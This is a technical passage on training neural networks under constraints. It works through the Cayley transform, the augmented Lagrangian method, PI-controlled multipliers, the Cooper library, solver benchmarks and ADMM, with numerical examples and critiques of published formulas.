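Yang and colleagues needed orthogonal directions for their explainable neural network, or xNN, the sum of learned curves described earlier. They start with an orthogonal matrix and update it with the Cayley transform, which rotates the directions instead of adding something to them. If $G$ is the gradient with respect to $W$ and $\tau$ is the step size, the update is

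$$W\leftarrow\Big(I+\frac{\tau}{2}A\Big)^{-1}\Big(I-\frac{\tau}{2}A\Big)W,\qquad A=GW^\top-WG^\top.$$

Swapping the rows and columns of $A$ reverses its sign, so the two factors in front of $W$ combine into a rotation, which preserves lengths and right angles. For a single direction $(1, 0)$ with gradient $(0, -2)$ and $\tau=0.1$, an ordinary gradient step gives $(1, 0.2)$, which is longer than 1. The Cayley update gives a vector of length exactly 1, approximately $(0.980, 0.198)$.

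In xNN the transform is a rule for updating the weights, so training stores $W$ itself. A program can also use the transform as a reparameterisation by training the entries of $A$ freely and calculating a rotation from them. Yang and colleagues update $W$ with a fixed $\tau$ of 0.1 and use Adam for the other parameters, so Adam's rescaling does not affect the orthogonality constraint.

Experiments compared xNN with an earlier version that had no orthogonality, normalization or smoothness requirements. On simulated data made from four curves along perpendicular directions, xNN recovered all four, while the earlier version split a sine curve between two similar components. With 10,000 examples for training and validation, the mean squared error on new data was 1.004 for xNN and 1.005 for the earlier version, where random noise alone accounts for 1. On another task, which didn't fit xNN's assumptions,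 the errors were 1.027 for xNN and 1.003 for the earlier version. The experiments changed several requirements at once, so the difference may not come from orthogonality.

### When a simple set is not enough

Ramirez and colleagues recommend enforcing a constraint directly when projection takes little compute or a suitable parameterisation exists. By that rule, designers who want non-negative weights, intervals or shares seldom need to train multipliers. They can still use the gradient after training to find how much the loss would fall if the constraint were loosened slightly. At $(0.75, 0.25)$ both slopes of the original loss are −0.15, so the multiplier is 0.15.

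Combining simple sets can make projection harder. Suppose a designer also wants to cap each detector's share of the output at 60%. Projecting $(0.9, 0.4)$ onto the simplex gives $(0.75, 0.25)$, and clipping at 0.6 gives $(0.6, 0.25)$, which no longer sums to 1. Repeating the two projections approaches $(0.6, 0.4)$, but this adds an inner loop to every training step.

The inequalities of a logical neuron tie its bias to all its weights, and no simple formula gives the nearest feasible point, so finding it requires solving a quadratic program. Yang, Gu and Yuan (2026), in *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks*, use quadratic-program solvers to impose linear constraints on the outputs of a network's layers. Solving one small program per neuron may be practical, but the total computation grows with the number of neurons and training steps.

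The rule also fails for constraints on a network's outputs, such as keeping an average predicted probability above 70%. That average depends on every weight and every example, so finding the nearest feasible weights could be as hard as training the network.

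## The augmented Lagrangian method

A quadratic penalty always leaves some violation, and making the violation small takes a coefficient so large that training slows down. The augmented Lagrangian method, also called the method of multipliers, removes the violation with a moderate coefficient. It adds a second term, the violation times a multiplier, and adjusts the multiplier during training. Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell introduced the method in 1969.

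The method needs only the value and slope of each constraint, so it works where projection is impractical. *Learning Neural Feedback Linearization for Data-driven Systems via Augmented Lagrangian* (Lakshmi Priya and Schwung, 2026) uses it to train a controller for an electric motor. The constraints link the derivatives of several learned functions at every data point, and no simple formula gives the nearest weights that satisfy them.

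### Adding a price to the penalty

The violation of the sum constraint on the two shares is $c=w_1+w_2-1$. With a quadratic penalty and $\rho=1$, training ends at $(0.8, 0.3)$, where $c=0.1$ and the penalty's slope of $\rho c=0.1$ balances the slope of the loss, whereas at $c=0$ the penalty's slope is zero.

The remedy is a term whose slope doesn't vanish at $c=0$:

$$L(w_1,w_2)+\nu c+\frac{\rho}{2}c^2.$$

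This is the augmented Lagrangian. The two added terms have a combined slope of $\nu+\rho c$. In the first round $\nu$ is 0 and the combined slope is 0.1, which is a first estimate of the correct price, 0.15. The method makes this estimate the new multiplier,

$$\nu\leftarrow\nu+\rho c,$$

and minimises again:

| Round | Multiplier $\nu$ | Best weights | Violation $c$ | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
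| 1 | 0 | (0.800, 0.300) | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.100 | (0.767, 0.267) | 0.033 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 0.133 | (0.756, 0.256) | 0.011 | 0.144 |
| 4 | 0.144 | (0.752, 0.252) | 0.004 | 0.148 |

In general, a round that starts with the multiplier $\nu$ ends with the violation

$$c=\frac{2\,(0.15-\nu)}{1+2\rho}.$$

The violation is now proportional to the error in the multiplier, so it goes to zero as the multiplier approaches 0.15, whatever $\rho$ is. With $\rho=1$, each round divides the violation by 3, leaving 0.0004 after the sixth round. A quadratic penalty alone would need a coefficient of 364 to reach the same violation, and its condition number would be 729 instead of 3. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) also justifies adding the multiplier on the grounds that the penalty no longer has to become extreme, which eases the ill-conditioning.

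A larger $\rho$ still shrinks the violation in fewer rounds. With $\rho=10$, each round divides the violation by 21, but the total loss also curves 21 times as sharply in one direction as in the other, so each round takes more steps.

### Constraints with one side

The sum of the shares can be too high or too low, so its multiplier may take either sign. A non-negative weight breaks its constraint in only one direction. Write such a constraint as $g\le 0$, with $g=-w$ for a non-negative weight. The update becomes

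$$\lambda\leftarrow\max(0,\ \lambda+\rho g),$$

and the function to minimise is

$$L+\frac{1}{2\rho}\Big(\max(0,\lambda+\rho g)^2-\lambda^2\Big).$$

When $\lambda+\rho g$ is positive, this equals $L+\lambda g+\tfrac{\rho}{2}g^2$, as before. Otherwise the added part is constant and has no effect on the weights.

Again with $\rho=1$, the weight that the data would set to −0.3 becomes −0.15, −0.075 and −0.0375 in successive rounds, while the multiplier rises through 0.15, 0.225 and 0.2625 towards 0.3. If the data would set the weight to 0.2, the first round gives 0.2 and the multiplier stays at 0. If the multiplier were allowed to fall below zero, it would become negative and later rounds would push this valid weight down to 0.

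The form of the constraint also matters. Lavado and colleagues write non-negativity as the equation $\max(0,-w)=0$. The left side is never negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. The method still reaches the correct answer, because the multiplier then acts as the coefficient of a linear penalty, and any value from 0.3 upwards gives a weight of exactly 0. But the linear penalty brings back the corner at zero, which can keep ordinary training from converging.

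Squaring a constraint causes a worse problem. Lavado and colleagues express orthogonality through the single number $\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2$, which is flat wherever $W^\top W=I$, so no finite multiplier can balance the slope of the loss there. In the example of the two shares, suppose $c^2=0$ replaces $c=0$ as the constraint. With $\rho=1$, the sum then exceeds 1 by 0.243, 0.212 and 0.192 in the first three rounds, compared with 0.1, 0.033 and 0.011 before. The multiplier has become the coefficient of a quadratic penalty, and it grows slowly. Treating each entry of $W^\top W-I$ as its own constraint avoids this but requires more multipliers.

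### Training on batches

The classical method solves each round's inner problem to a set accuracy, which it tightens from round to round. This is hard with a neural network because a batch of examples gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient. *Training neural networks under physical constraints using a stochastic augmented Lagrangian approach* (Dener, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adapts the method to noisy gradients. The network was meant to replace a slow calculation of particle collisions in a fusion simulation, and its predictions had to conserve mass, momentum and energy.

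Their algorithm starts with all multipliers at zero and works as follows:

1. Shuffle the data and divide it into batches. Set $\rho$ to 100 after the first shuffle, 200 after the second and 300 after the third.
2. Make one pass over the data, using gradient training to reduce the augmented Lagrangian. This replaces the full minimisation.
3. Compare the violation with the best one recorded so far. The pass counts as progress if the new violation is at most $\eta$ times the best, where $\eta$ is a fraction that the user chooses.
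4. If there was enough progress, stop if the loss and the violation are both within their tolerances. Otherwise add $\rho$ times the violation to the multipliers, record the new best and leave $\rho$ alone.
5. If there was too little progress, leave the multipliers alone and double $\rho$, up to a cap of $10^9$.
6. Return the learning rate to its initial value and go back to step 2. Reshuffle after ten passes.

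The last step is there because their program lowers the learning rate whenever the loss stalls. Each change to the multipliers or to $\rho$ creates a new optimization problem, and the constraint violation hardly fell when training continued at the reduced rate.

The two shares show how steps 4 and 5 interact. Suppose that each pass solves its inner problem exactly, that $\rho$ starts at 1 and $\eta$ is 0.25, and that the weights start at $(0,0)$, where the violation has size 1:

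| Round | $\rho$ | Multiplier | Violation | Limit for progress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.250 | Multiplier rises to 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.025 | $\rho$ doubles |
| 3 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.025 | Multiplier rises to 0.14 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.004 | 0.005 | Multiplier rises to 0.148 |

Lavado and colleagues use this algorithm for general constraints on a network's weights, but they compare squared violations in step 3. With the same $\eta$ of 0.25, a violation then only has to halve to count as progress, so the second round would pass and $\rho$ would stay at 1. They also square the violation in the stopping test. A tolerance of $10^{-6}$ therefore permits a violation of 0.001, so tolerances in the two versions are not directly comparable.

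The cap in step 5 guards against extreme curvature, but it never applies with these settings. Ten doublings from 300 bring $\rho$ to only about 307,000, and the next shuffle then resets it.

Dener and colleagues compared their method with a fixed penalty over 30 passes. On new data, a network trained without constraints had a median violation of about $10^{-3}$, and the fixed penalty reduced this only slightly. The augmented Lagrangian reduced it to about $10^{-6}$, small enough for the simulation, and also gave more accurate predictions. But the fixed penalty multiplied the squared violation by 0.3, whereas the augmented Lagrangian started with a factor of 50. The researchers had chosen 0.3 by hand because it gave the best balance. They did not test a growing penalty without multipliers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the multipliers from that of a much larger coefficient.

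One pass per round is also an arbitrary amount of work. *An Adaptive Augmented Lagrangian Method for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) instead varies the amount of work and compares this with spending 100 passes on every inner problem. Varying the work avoids long computations in early rounds, when the multipliers are still inaccurate, and gives more accurate solutions in later rounds, when the problems are harder.

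### What is guaranteed for a non-convex network

Lavado and colleagues write that the method's convergence does not depend on $\rho$. That is right for the two shares, but not in general. Take the earlier problem of minimising $-5x_1^2+x_2^2$ subject to $x_1=1$, whose multiplier is 10. With the correct price and no quadratic term, the part that depends on $x_1$ is

$$-5x_1^2+10\,(x_1-1),$$

which has a peak at $x_1=1$. Gradient training moves away from the answer even though the price is exactly right. Adding $\tfrac{\rho}{2}(x_1-1)^2$ turns the peak into a valley once $\rho$ exceeds 10.

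Solving the problem in full rounds requires an even larger coefficient. Each round multiplies the error in the multiplier by $-10/(\rho-10)$. The method converges with $\rho=30$, because the error halves and changes sign each round, but with $\rho=20$ the multiplier alternates between 0 and 20 forever.

The same approach also works for the cosine example, where minimizing a weighted sum could not find the constrained minimum at $\pi/6$ for any choice of weights. With the right multiplier and $\rho$ above about 1.54, the augmented Lagrangian has a local minimum there.

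Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, give the general guarantee for a version that takes one gradient step between multiplier updates. Each well-behaved local solution has a threshold for $\rho$ above which training converges to that solution, provided it starts close by and takes small enough steps. Conversely, any point to which training converges in this way is a local solution of the constrained problem.

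This leaves out a good deal:

- Nobody knows the threshold in advance, because it depends on the solution.
- Training from random weights may never come close to a feasible solution, and the one it finds may be poor.
- The proof needs a loss and constraints that are smooth, whereas a ReLU network has corners.
- The slopes of the active constraints must be independent of one another. A squared constraint fails this test because its slope is zero.

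That analysis doesn't cover the noise that batches add. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues reviewed the available algorithms in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) and found none with a guarantee for non-smooth networks with noisy inequality constraints. In *A stochastic Lagrangian-based method for nonconvex empirical risk minimization with nonlinear constraints*, Papadimitriou has since proved that a batch version of the augmented Lagrangian converges on average, but only for smooth losses.

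These methods can fail even on a single ReLU neuron. In *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning*, Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues (2026) constructed a problem in which the neuron's input starts below zero for every example, so its output is always zero. Small changes to the weights then alter neither the loss nor the constraint, and every method they tested stays at its starting point, however far that is from the feasible set.

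Constraints on weights are easier to handle because batches add no noise to them. The slope of a sum constraint is also never zero, so a violation still affects the weight updates when a neuron is silent. Shares, intervals and the inequalities of a logical neuron are linear in the weights. The review by Kliachkin and colleagues includes a smoothed augmented Lagrangian method, SSL-ALM, whose convergence theory covers linear constraints if the loss is smooth. The review also lists methods for smooth non-linear constraints without noise. Bosák and colleagues consider many of these impractical for neural networks because the methods store the curvature between every pair of weights, but this storage is manageable with only 11 parameters.

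### Updating the price at every step

Many programs for constrained deep learning alternate between one gradient step on the weights and one step on the multiplier, instead of working in rounds. Without the quadratic term, this tends to oscillate. The multiplier keeps rising as long as there is any violation, so by the time the weights reach the feasible set, the multiplier is too large and the weights overshoot.

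The table follows the sum of the two shares from the best unconstrained fit, $(0.9, 0.4)$. The weights move by 0.25 times the gradient, and the multiplier by 0.5 times the violation:

| Step | Sum without the quadratic term | Sum with $\rho=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.300 | 1.300 |
| 1 | 1.225 | 1.150 |
| 2 | 1.113 | 1.075 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.038 |
| 4 | 0.916 | 1.019 |
| 5 | 0.873 | 1.009 |
| 6 | 0.873 | 1.005 |

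Without the quadratic term, the sum is exactly right at the third step, but by then the multiplier has reached 0.319, more than twice its correct value.

Engineers who design thermostats and cruise controls know this problem well. Their standard remedy is a proportional-integral, or PI, controller. The integral part accumulates past errors, as an ordinary multiplier does. The proportional part responds to the current error, so in each update it contributes the change in the error since the last one:

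$$\nu_{t+1}=\nu_t+\eta_{\text{dual}}\,c_t+\omega\,(c_t-c_{t-1}).$$

When the violation is shrinking, the last term is negative and slows the multiplier's growth. Researchers had found that this works well in deep learning, but it had no convergence guarantee.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien proved in a 2026 ICLR paper that this update amounts to the augmented Lagrangian method. For equality constraints, the two methods produce identical weights at every step if $\omega=\rho$ and the starting multipliers are matched. In the example with $\rho=1$, the effective multiplier on the weights, $\nu+c$, takes the values 0.3, 0.225 and 0.1875. The PI update with $\omega=1$ and a starting multiplier of 0.15 gives the same three values, so it reproduces the right-hand column of the table. The result also holds for Adam, because Adam receives the same gradients under both methods.

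For inequality constraints, the two methods follow different paths because they apply the limit at zero at different points in the calculation. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove a weaker result for this case: both methods can settle at the same solutions.

Because of the equivalence, programmers can use the usual schedules for raising $\rho$ to choose $\omega$. A larger $\omega$ damps oscillation and makes more solutions reachable, but it also worsens the conditioning, just as a large $\rho$ does.

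It also shows when PI control is unsuitable. If training takes several steps between multiplier updates, only the first matches the augmented Lagrangian. The rest minimise the loss plus a fixed multiplier times the constraint violation, and this sum may have a peak at the solution. The algorithm of Dener and colleagues takes a whole pass between updates, so replacing its quadratic term with a PI update would lose the guarantee. Optimisers that use curvature also break the match, because the quadratic term changes the curvature and the PI update does not. Lavado and colleagues used one such optimiser, L-BFGS, for white-box models because these have few parameters. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in both cases.

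### The Cooper library

*Cooper* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that adds these updates to PyTorch, a widely used program for training neural networks. The user writes a function that returns the loss and the violation of each constraint. At each training step, the library combines these into a Lagrangian, computes the gradients, updates the weights with an ordinary optimiser such as Adam, and raises each multiplier in proportion to its constraint's violation. It then sets any negative inequality multiplier to zero.

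The user can choose a plain Lagrangian, an augmented Lagrangian or a quadratic penalty for each constraint separately. For the last two, Cooper's *Penalty Coefficients* documentation describes an option that multiplies $\rho$ by a growth factor whenever the violation exceeds a tolerance. Dener and colleagues instead raise $\rho$ only when the violation has stopped falling fast enough. Under Cooper's rule, $\rho$ keeps growing even while the multiplier is steadily reducing the violation, so a tight tolerance can make $\rho$ needlessly large.

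Cooper also includes a PI update called nuPI. According to Cooper's *Torch Optimizers* page, nuPI can smooth the violation over recent steps before applying the proportional part, which helps when batches make the violation noisy. Without smoothing, nuPI follows the update that Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien analysed.

Gallego-Posada and colleagues advise against using Cooper when a specialised algorithm exists, so clipping and projection remain the first choice for radii and shares.

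### How the solvers compare

Kliachkin and colleagues trained networks to predict whether people in Oklahoma earn more than $50,000, while keeping the loss similar for white and non-white people. They ran four constrained methods ten times each. The two augmented Lagrangian methods gave the best compromise between fairness and accuracy. Ordinary training misclassified 20.9% of new cases, compared with 22.3% for the smoothed augmented Lagrangian method (SSL-ALM) and 24.4% for the plain one. Another method, which alternates between reducing the loss and reducing the violation, satisfied the constraint best but reduced the loss less.

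In a second experiment, on people in Virginia in five marital-status groups, a fixed penalty did about as well as the constrained methods. However, finding the penalty coefficient took preliminary runs, and the results were sensitive to it.

Bosák and colleagues tested SSL-ALM and a new method of their own on eight tasks. One task constrains weights directly, requiring the squared weights in each layer of an income predictor to sum to at most 4. Ordinary training far exceeded the limit and reached a training loss of 0.186. SSL-ALM and the new method both satisfied it almost exactly, with a training loss of 0.373. This shows that multipliers can enforce a limit on weights, but the benchmark doesn't compare them with projection, which would also handle this constraint by shrinking any layer that is too large.

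Other tasks show that a constrained method can satisfy its constraints and still learn the task badly. One task required a similar loss on each of 100 classes of photographs, which makes 9,900 constraints. SSL-ALM met them with a training loss of 4.577. A network that gives every class a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.605 on each class, so SSL-ALM could meet the constraints while learning almost nothing. Ordinary training met the same constraints without enforcing them and reached a loss of 0.000. On a physics task, SSL-ALM satisfied the boundary condition, but its error on the equation itself averaged more than 5,000. A fixed penalty reduced that error to 0.153 and left a violation of 0.0085.

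These were the best runs from a search over 100 combinations of settings for SSL-ALM on the classification tasks and 360 for the researchers' own method. Multipliers remove the need to guess a penalty coefficient, but they add step sizes and a value of $\rho$ to choose. The extra computing time is small. With 9,900 constraints, a pass over the data took 1.98 seconds with SSL-ALM, compared with 1.71 seconds without constraints.

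### The violation that remains

The multiplier approaches its correct value without reaching it, so some constraint violation always remains when training stops. If the two-share run ends after three rounds, the weights are about $(0.756, 0.256)$ and sum to 1.011, an excess that hardly matters when reading them as shares.

A small constraint violation matters more when the constraint protects a strict guarantee. For example, a logical AND neuron with a truth threshold of 0.9 and two weights of 1.2 needs a bias of at least 1.14. If training stops with the bias at 1.139, two inputs that are only just true, at 0.9, produce an output of 0.899. This is below the threshold, so the conjunction doesn't count as true even though both inputs do.

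A strict reading therefore requires projecting the weights onto the feasible set after training. Raising the bias to 1.14 repairs the AND, and subtracting about 0.006 from each share gives $(0.75, 0.25)$. Even when the projection requires solving a quadratic program, it happens only once instead of at every training step.

Projection changes the network slightly, so the accuracy measured beforehand no longer applies. Suppose again that the two-share network reports a tower when its output exceeds 0.5, and that the detectors output 0.665 and 0. Projection lowers the network's output from 0.502 to 0.499, so it misses a tower it previously reported. When the constraint violation is small, few examples lie this close to the threshold, but only a new test on held-out data can show how many do. If accuracy drops noticeably, a short period of projected training can recover some of it while keeping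 the weights in the feasible set.

For inequalities, a designer can also aim slightly inside the feasible set. If training requires a bias of at least 1.142 but stops 0.001 short, at 1.141, the AND still works. This isn't possible for the sum of the shares, which must equal 1 exactly.

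## ADMM: splitting the fit from the constraint

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) projects onto the feasible set in every round, whereas the augmented Lagrangian method projects only after training. ADMM keeps two copies of the weights. One copy, $\theta$, is fitted to the data and may leave the feasible set, while the other, $\mu$, always lies inside it. A third list of numbers, $u$, accumulates the difference between the copies and pulls them together. Glowinski and Marrocco, and separately Gabay and Mercier, proposed the method in the mid-1970s.

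### From one constraint to three updates

The original problem is to minimise $L(w)$ over weights $w$ in the feasible set $S$. ADMM rewrites it as

$$\min_{\theta,\mu}\ L(\theta)+I_S(\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta=\mu,$$

where the indicator $I_S(\mu)$ is 0 if $\mu$ lies in $S$ and infinite otherwise. The problem hasn't changed, because two equal copies amount to one set of weights. But the data now affect only $\theta$, the feasible set affects only $\mu$, and the link between them is a plain equation.

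Each equation $\theta_i=\mu_i$ gets its own multiplier $\lambda_i$, so the augmented Lagrangian is

$$L(\theta)+I_S(\mu)+\sum_i\lambda_i(\theta_i-\mu_i)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-\mu\|^2.$$

Setting $u=\lambda/\rho$ and completing the square turns the last two terms into $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-\mu+u\|^2$, apart from a part that depends only on $u$. ADMM minimises over one copy at a time and then updates the multiplier:

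$$\theta\leftarrow\arg\min_\theta\ L(\theta)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-\mu+u\|^2,$$

$$\mu\leftarrow\arg\min_\mu\ I_S(\mu)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-\mu+u\|^2=P(\theta+u),$$

$$u\leftarrow u+\theta-\mu.$$

The $\theta$ step is ordinary training with an extra term that pulls $\theta$ towards $\mu-u$. In the $\mu$ step, the objective is infinite outside $S$, so the solution is the point of $S$ nearest to $\theta+u$, which is the projection $P(\theta+u)$. The coefficient $\rho$ scales all the distances equally, so it doesn't affect which point is nearest. The $u$ step is the usual multiplier update, $\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\rho(\theta-\mu)$, divided by $\rho$.

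### The two shares again

For the two detectors with $\rho=1$, the $\theta$ step returns the point halfway between the best fit, $(0.9, 0.4)$, and $\mu-u$. If we start from $\mu=(0.5, 0.5)$ and $u=0$, the first $\theta$ is $(0.7, 0.45)$, which sums to 1.15. The projection subtracts 0.075 from each entry to give $\mu=(0.625, 0.375)$, and both entries of $u$ become 0.075.

| Round | $\theta$ | Sum of $\theta$ | $\mu$ | Each entry of $u$ |
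|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.450) | 1.150 | (0.625, 0.375) | 0.075 |
| 2 | (0.725, 0.350) | 1.075 | (0.6875, 0.3125) | 0.1125 |
| 3 | (0.738, 0.300) | 1.038 | (0.719, 0.281) | 0.131 |
| 4 | (0.744, 0.275) | 1.019 | (0.734, 0.266) | 0.141 |

Both copies approach $(0.75, 0.25)$, and $u$ approaches 0.15, the multiplier of the sum constraint. For other values of $\rho$, the product $\rho u$ approaches 0.15.

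Only the $\mu$ values in the table are valid pairs of shares. After two rounds, the loss is 0.0166 at $\theta$ and 0.0264 at $\mu$. The best feasible loss is 0.0225, so the loss at $\theta$ is lower than any valid network can reach. A researcher who measures accuracy on $\theta$ and checks the constraint on $\mu$ therefore reports a combination that no network can achieve. For a white-box network, $\mu$ is the copy to test and deploy.

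Projected gradient descent produced the same values of $\mu$ earlier, with steps of half the gradient. ADMM has no advantage here, because projecting onto the simplex is easy and the loss is simple. It becomes more useful when a designer combines constraints. To cap each share at 60%, for example, a program can keep one feasible copy on the simplex and another between 0 and 0.6, each with its own $u$. Each needs only its own simple projection, and all the copies approach $(0.6, 0.4)$. Until they converge, though, each feasible copy may violate the other's constraint.

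ADMM also avoids the mismatch between Adam and ordinary projection. Projecting after each Adam step could leave the shares stuck at $(0.65, 0.35)$. In ADMM, Adam handles only the $\theta$ step, which has no constraint, and it stops only where the gradient of that step's objective is zero. At $(0.65, 0.35)$ this would require $u=(0.25, 0.05)$. Adding those unequal amounts to the shares and projecting gives $(0.75, 0.25)$, so the shares do not stay at $(0.65, 0.35)$.

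### Choosing $\rho$ and deciding when to stop

The copies can nearly agree before training has finished. With $\rho=100$, the first round gives a $\theta$ of about $(0.504, 0.499)$ and a $\mu$ of about $(0.502, 0.498)$. The copies differ by only 0.0015 per weight, but both are far from $(0.75, 0.25)$, because the strong pull towards $\mu$ has kept $\theta$ from moving much to fit the data.

The standard stopping rule therefore checks two lengths:

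$$\|\theta-\mu\|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\rho\,\|\mu_{\text{new}}-\mu_{\text{old}}\|.$$

In this example they are about 0.002 and 0.35, so the second check reveals the problem. A common rule uses the same two numbers to adjust $\rho$. It doubles $\rho$ when the disagreement is more than ten times the second length, and halves it when the second length is more than ten times the disagreement. Since $u=\lambda/\rho$, the program must also double $u$ whenever it halves $\rho$.

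### Two slips in a published version

Lavado and colleagues present ADMM as a way to impose hard constraints on white-box networks, but their formulas contain two slips that matter to anyone implementing them.

The first is that they minimise $F(\theta)+C(\mu)$, where $F$ is the loss and $C$ measures how far the constraint is violated. Since the copies $\theta$ and $\mu$ must agree, this is the same as minimising $F(w)+C(w)$, a fixed penalty with a coefficient of 1. If $C$ is the squared amount by which the sum of the two shares exceeds 1, the shares settle at $(0.78, 0.28)$, which sum to 1.06, and changing $\rho$ affects only how fast they get there. If $C$ is the linear penalty $\max(0,-w)$ and the data would set a weight to −2, the weight ends at −1. The formula is correct for soft constraints, such as a penalty on large weights, but a hard constraint requires $C$ to be the indicator function.

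The second slip is in the update for $u$, which they write as $u\leftarrow u+\rho(\theta-\mu)$. They define $u$ as $\lambda/\rho$, so dividing their update for $\lambda$, which is right, by $\rho$ gives $u\leftarrow u+\theta-\mu$. Lecture notes by Davenport, Egerstedt and Romberg (2021) give this version. *The Unseen Frontier* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on removing weights from language models that also uses an indicator, gives it too.

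The extra factor has no effect when $\rho=1$, but it can ruin training when $\rho$ is larger. For the non-negative weight whose unconstrained fit is −0.3, with $\rho=10$ and both $\mu$ and $u$ starting at 0, the correct update keeps $\mu$ at 0, the right answer. With the extra factor, $u$ overshoots further each round, and $\mu$ reaches about 12.9 by the fifth. Because that value is still non-negative, a check for constraint violations would not detect the error.

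Alternating between the copies differs from minimising over both at once, although Lavado and colleagues also describe the two as equivalent. In the two-share example, joint minimisation gives $\mu=(0.75, 0.25)$ in the first round, whereas ADMM only approaches it. Alternating makes each step easier, but the convergence proof for the augmented Lagrangian no longer applies, so ADMM needs its own.

### Training on batches

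The $\theta$ step asks for a full minimisation, which is impractical for a large network. Lavado and colleagues use a stochastic version, citing work by Ouyang and colleagues from 2013. It replaces the loss with a straight-line approximation based on the gradient $g$ from one batch, and adds a term that keeps $\theta$ near its current value. The minimum then has a formula:

$$\theta\leftarrow\frac{(\theta-\eta g)+\eta\rho\,(\mu-u)}{1+\eta\rho},$$

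where $\eta$ is the step size. This is a weighted average of an ordinary gradient step and the target $\mu-u$. With $\eta=0.5$ and $\rho=1$, the gradient step gets two thirds of the weight. Starting from $(0.5, 0.5)$ in both copies, the gradient step leads to $(0.7, 0.45)$, the average is $(0.633, 0.467)$, and the projection gives $(0.583, 0.417)$. The full minimisation would have reached $(0.625, 0.375)$.

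A noisy gradient disturbs $\theta$, and the noise then reaches $\mu$ through the projection. But $\mu$ stays feasible however noisy the batches are.

### What convergence theory covers

If the loss and the feasible set are convex and the problem has a solution with multipliers, then for any positive $\rho$ ADMM drives the disagreement between the copies to zero and the loss to the best feasible value. It often gets reasonably close within a few tens of rounds, but *ADMM for Efficient Deep Learning with Global Convergence* (Wang, Yu et al., 2019) notes that it can be slow to reach high accuracy even on simple problems.

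Non-convex sets are harder, as an earlier example shows. The best unconstrained weights were $(0.9, 1)$, only one weight could be non-zero, and projected gradient descent with steps of half the gradient stayed at $(0.9, 0)$ forever. ADMM with $\rho=1$ escapes from the same starting point:

| Round | $\theta$ | $\theta+u$ before projection | $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.5) | (0.9, 0) |
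| 2 | (0.9, 0.25) | (0.9, 0.75) | (0.9, 0) |
| 3 | (0.9, 0.125) | (0.9, 0.875) | (0.9, 0) |
| 4 | (0.9, 0.0625) | (0.9, 0.9375) | (0, 0.9375) |

Each time the projection sets the second weight to zero, $u$ accumulates the amount removed. By the fourth round the total exceeds 0.9, and the projection keeps the second weight as the only nonzero one. After that, $\mu$ approaches $(0, 1)$, the best allowed point.

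However, this depends on $\rho$. With $\rho=2$, the second entry of $u$ never exceeds 0.5, so $\mu$ stays at $(0.9, 0)$. With $\rho=0.5$, no point is stable and the weights keep swapping places. Only values of $\rho$ from 0.9 to about 1.1 make $(0, 1)$ the sole resting point.

Lee and colleagues prove a convergence result for a limit on the number of non-zero weights. The loss must be smooth, with a gradient that changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, and it may curve downwards by at most $\kappa$. If $\rho$ is large enough that

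$$\frac{\beta^2}{\rho}<\frac{\rho-\kappa}{2},$$

then any point on which the weights settle is one that projected gradient descent with step size $1/\rho$ could not improve. In the example $\beta=1$ and $\kappa=0$, so $\rho$ must exceed about 1.41. But every such $\rho$ is also large enough to make $(0.9, 0)$ a resting point. The theorem promises that training won't swap weights forever, and says nothing about finding the better of the two.

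Their proof is also for a slightly different algorithm from the one in their main equations. This version projects before it fits, so $\rho u$ always equals minus the gradient of the loss at $\theta$, and the proof relies on that equality. Its projection uses ordinary distances, while their method for language models uses weighted ones.

Wang and colleagues proved convergence for a different use of ADMM, which splits a network between its layers rather than separating the fit from a feasible set. Each layer's inputs and outputs become separate variables, and constraints require them to match. This is meant to avoid ordinary gradient training, in which the gradient can vanish on its way back through many layers, and to let many processor cores share the data. Their version converges from any starting point if $\rho$ is large enough, but only to a critical point, which may not be a minimum.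 The proof also covers only a relaxed problem, in which fixed quadratic penalties replace most of the matching constraints, so some mismatch can remain. Wang and colleagues cite experiments with an earlier version that needed over 7,000 processor cores for a network with 300 neurons.

*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) uses ADMM to bound a network's Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input. GENEOs limit this constant to 1. The method fits one set of variables to the data and requires a second set to satisfy a matrix inequality that bounds the constant. Updating the second set is a convex problem that a solver can solve exactly, although the computation required grows with the cube of the number of neurons. Because the loss and the equation linking the two sets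 are non-convex, Abdeen and colleagues offer no guarantee that the whole procedure converges. If it does, the network has the certified bound.

Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, criticise an older ADMM method for the same kind of problem because it lacks a guarantee and adds settings to tune. For networks with one hidden layer, they fix the output weights and the set of neurons active on each example. The remaining problem is convex, and they can solve it completely. When they started from networks trained with ADMM, this often gave much better solutions, so ADMM had evidently got stuck at points that another method could improve.

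### Training logical neural networks

Projecting onto the inequalities of a logical neuron requires solving a quadratic program if the truth threshold $\alpha$ is fixed. If training also adjusts $\alpha$, the inequalities contain products such as $\alpha w_i$, which make the nearest feasible point much harder to find.

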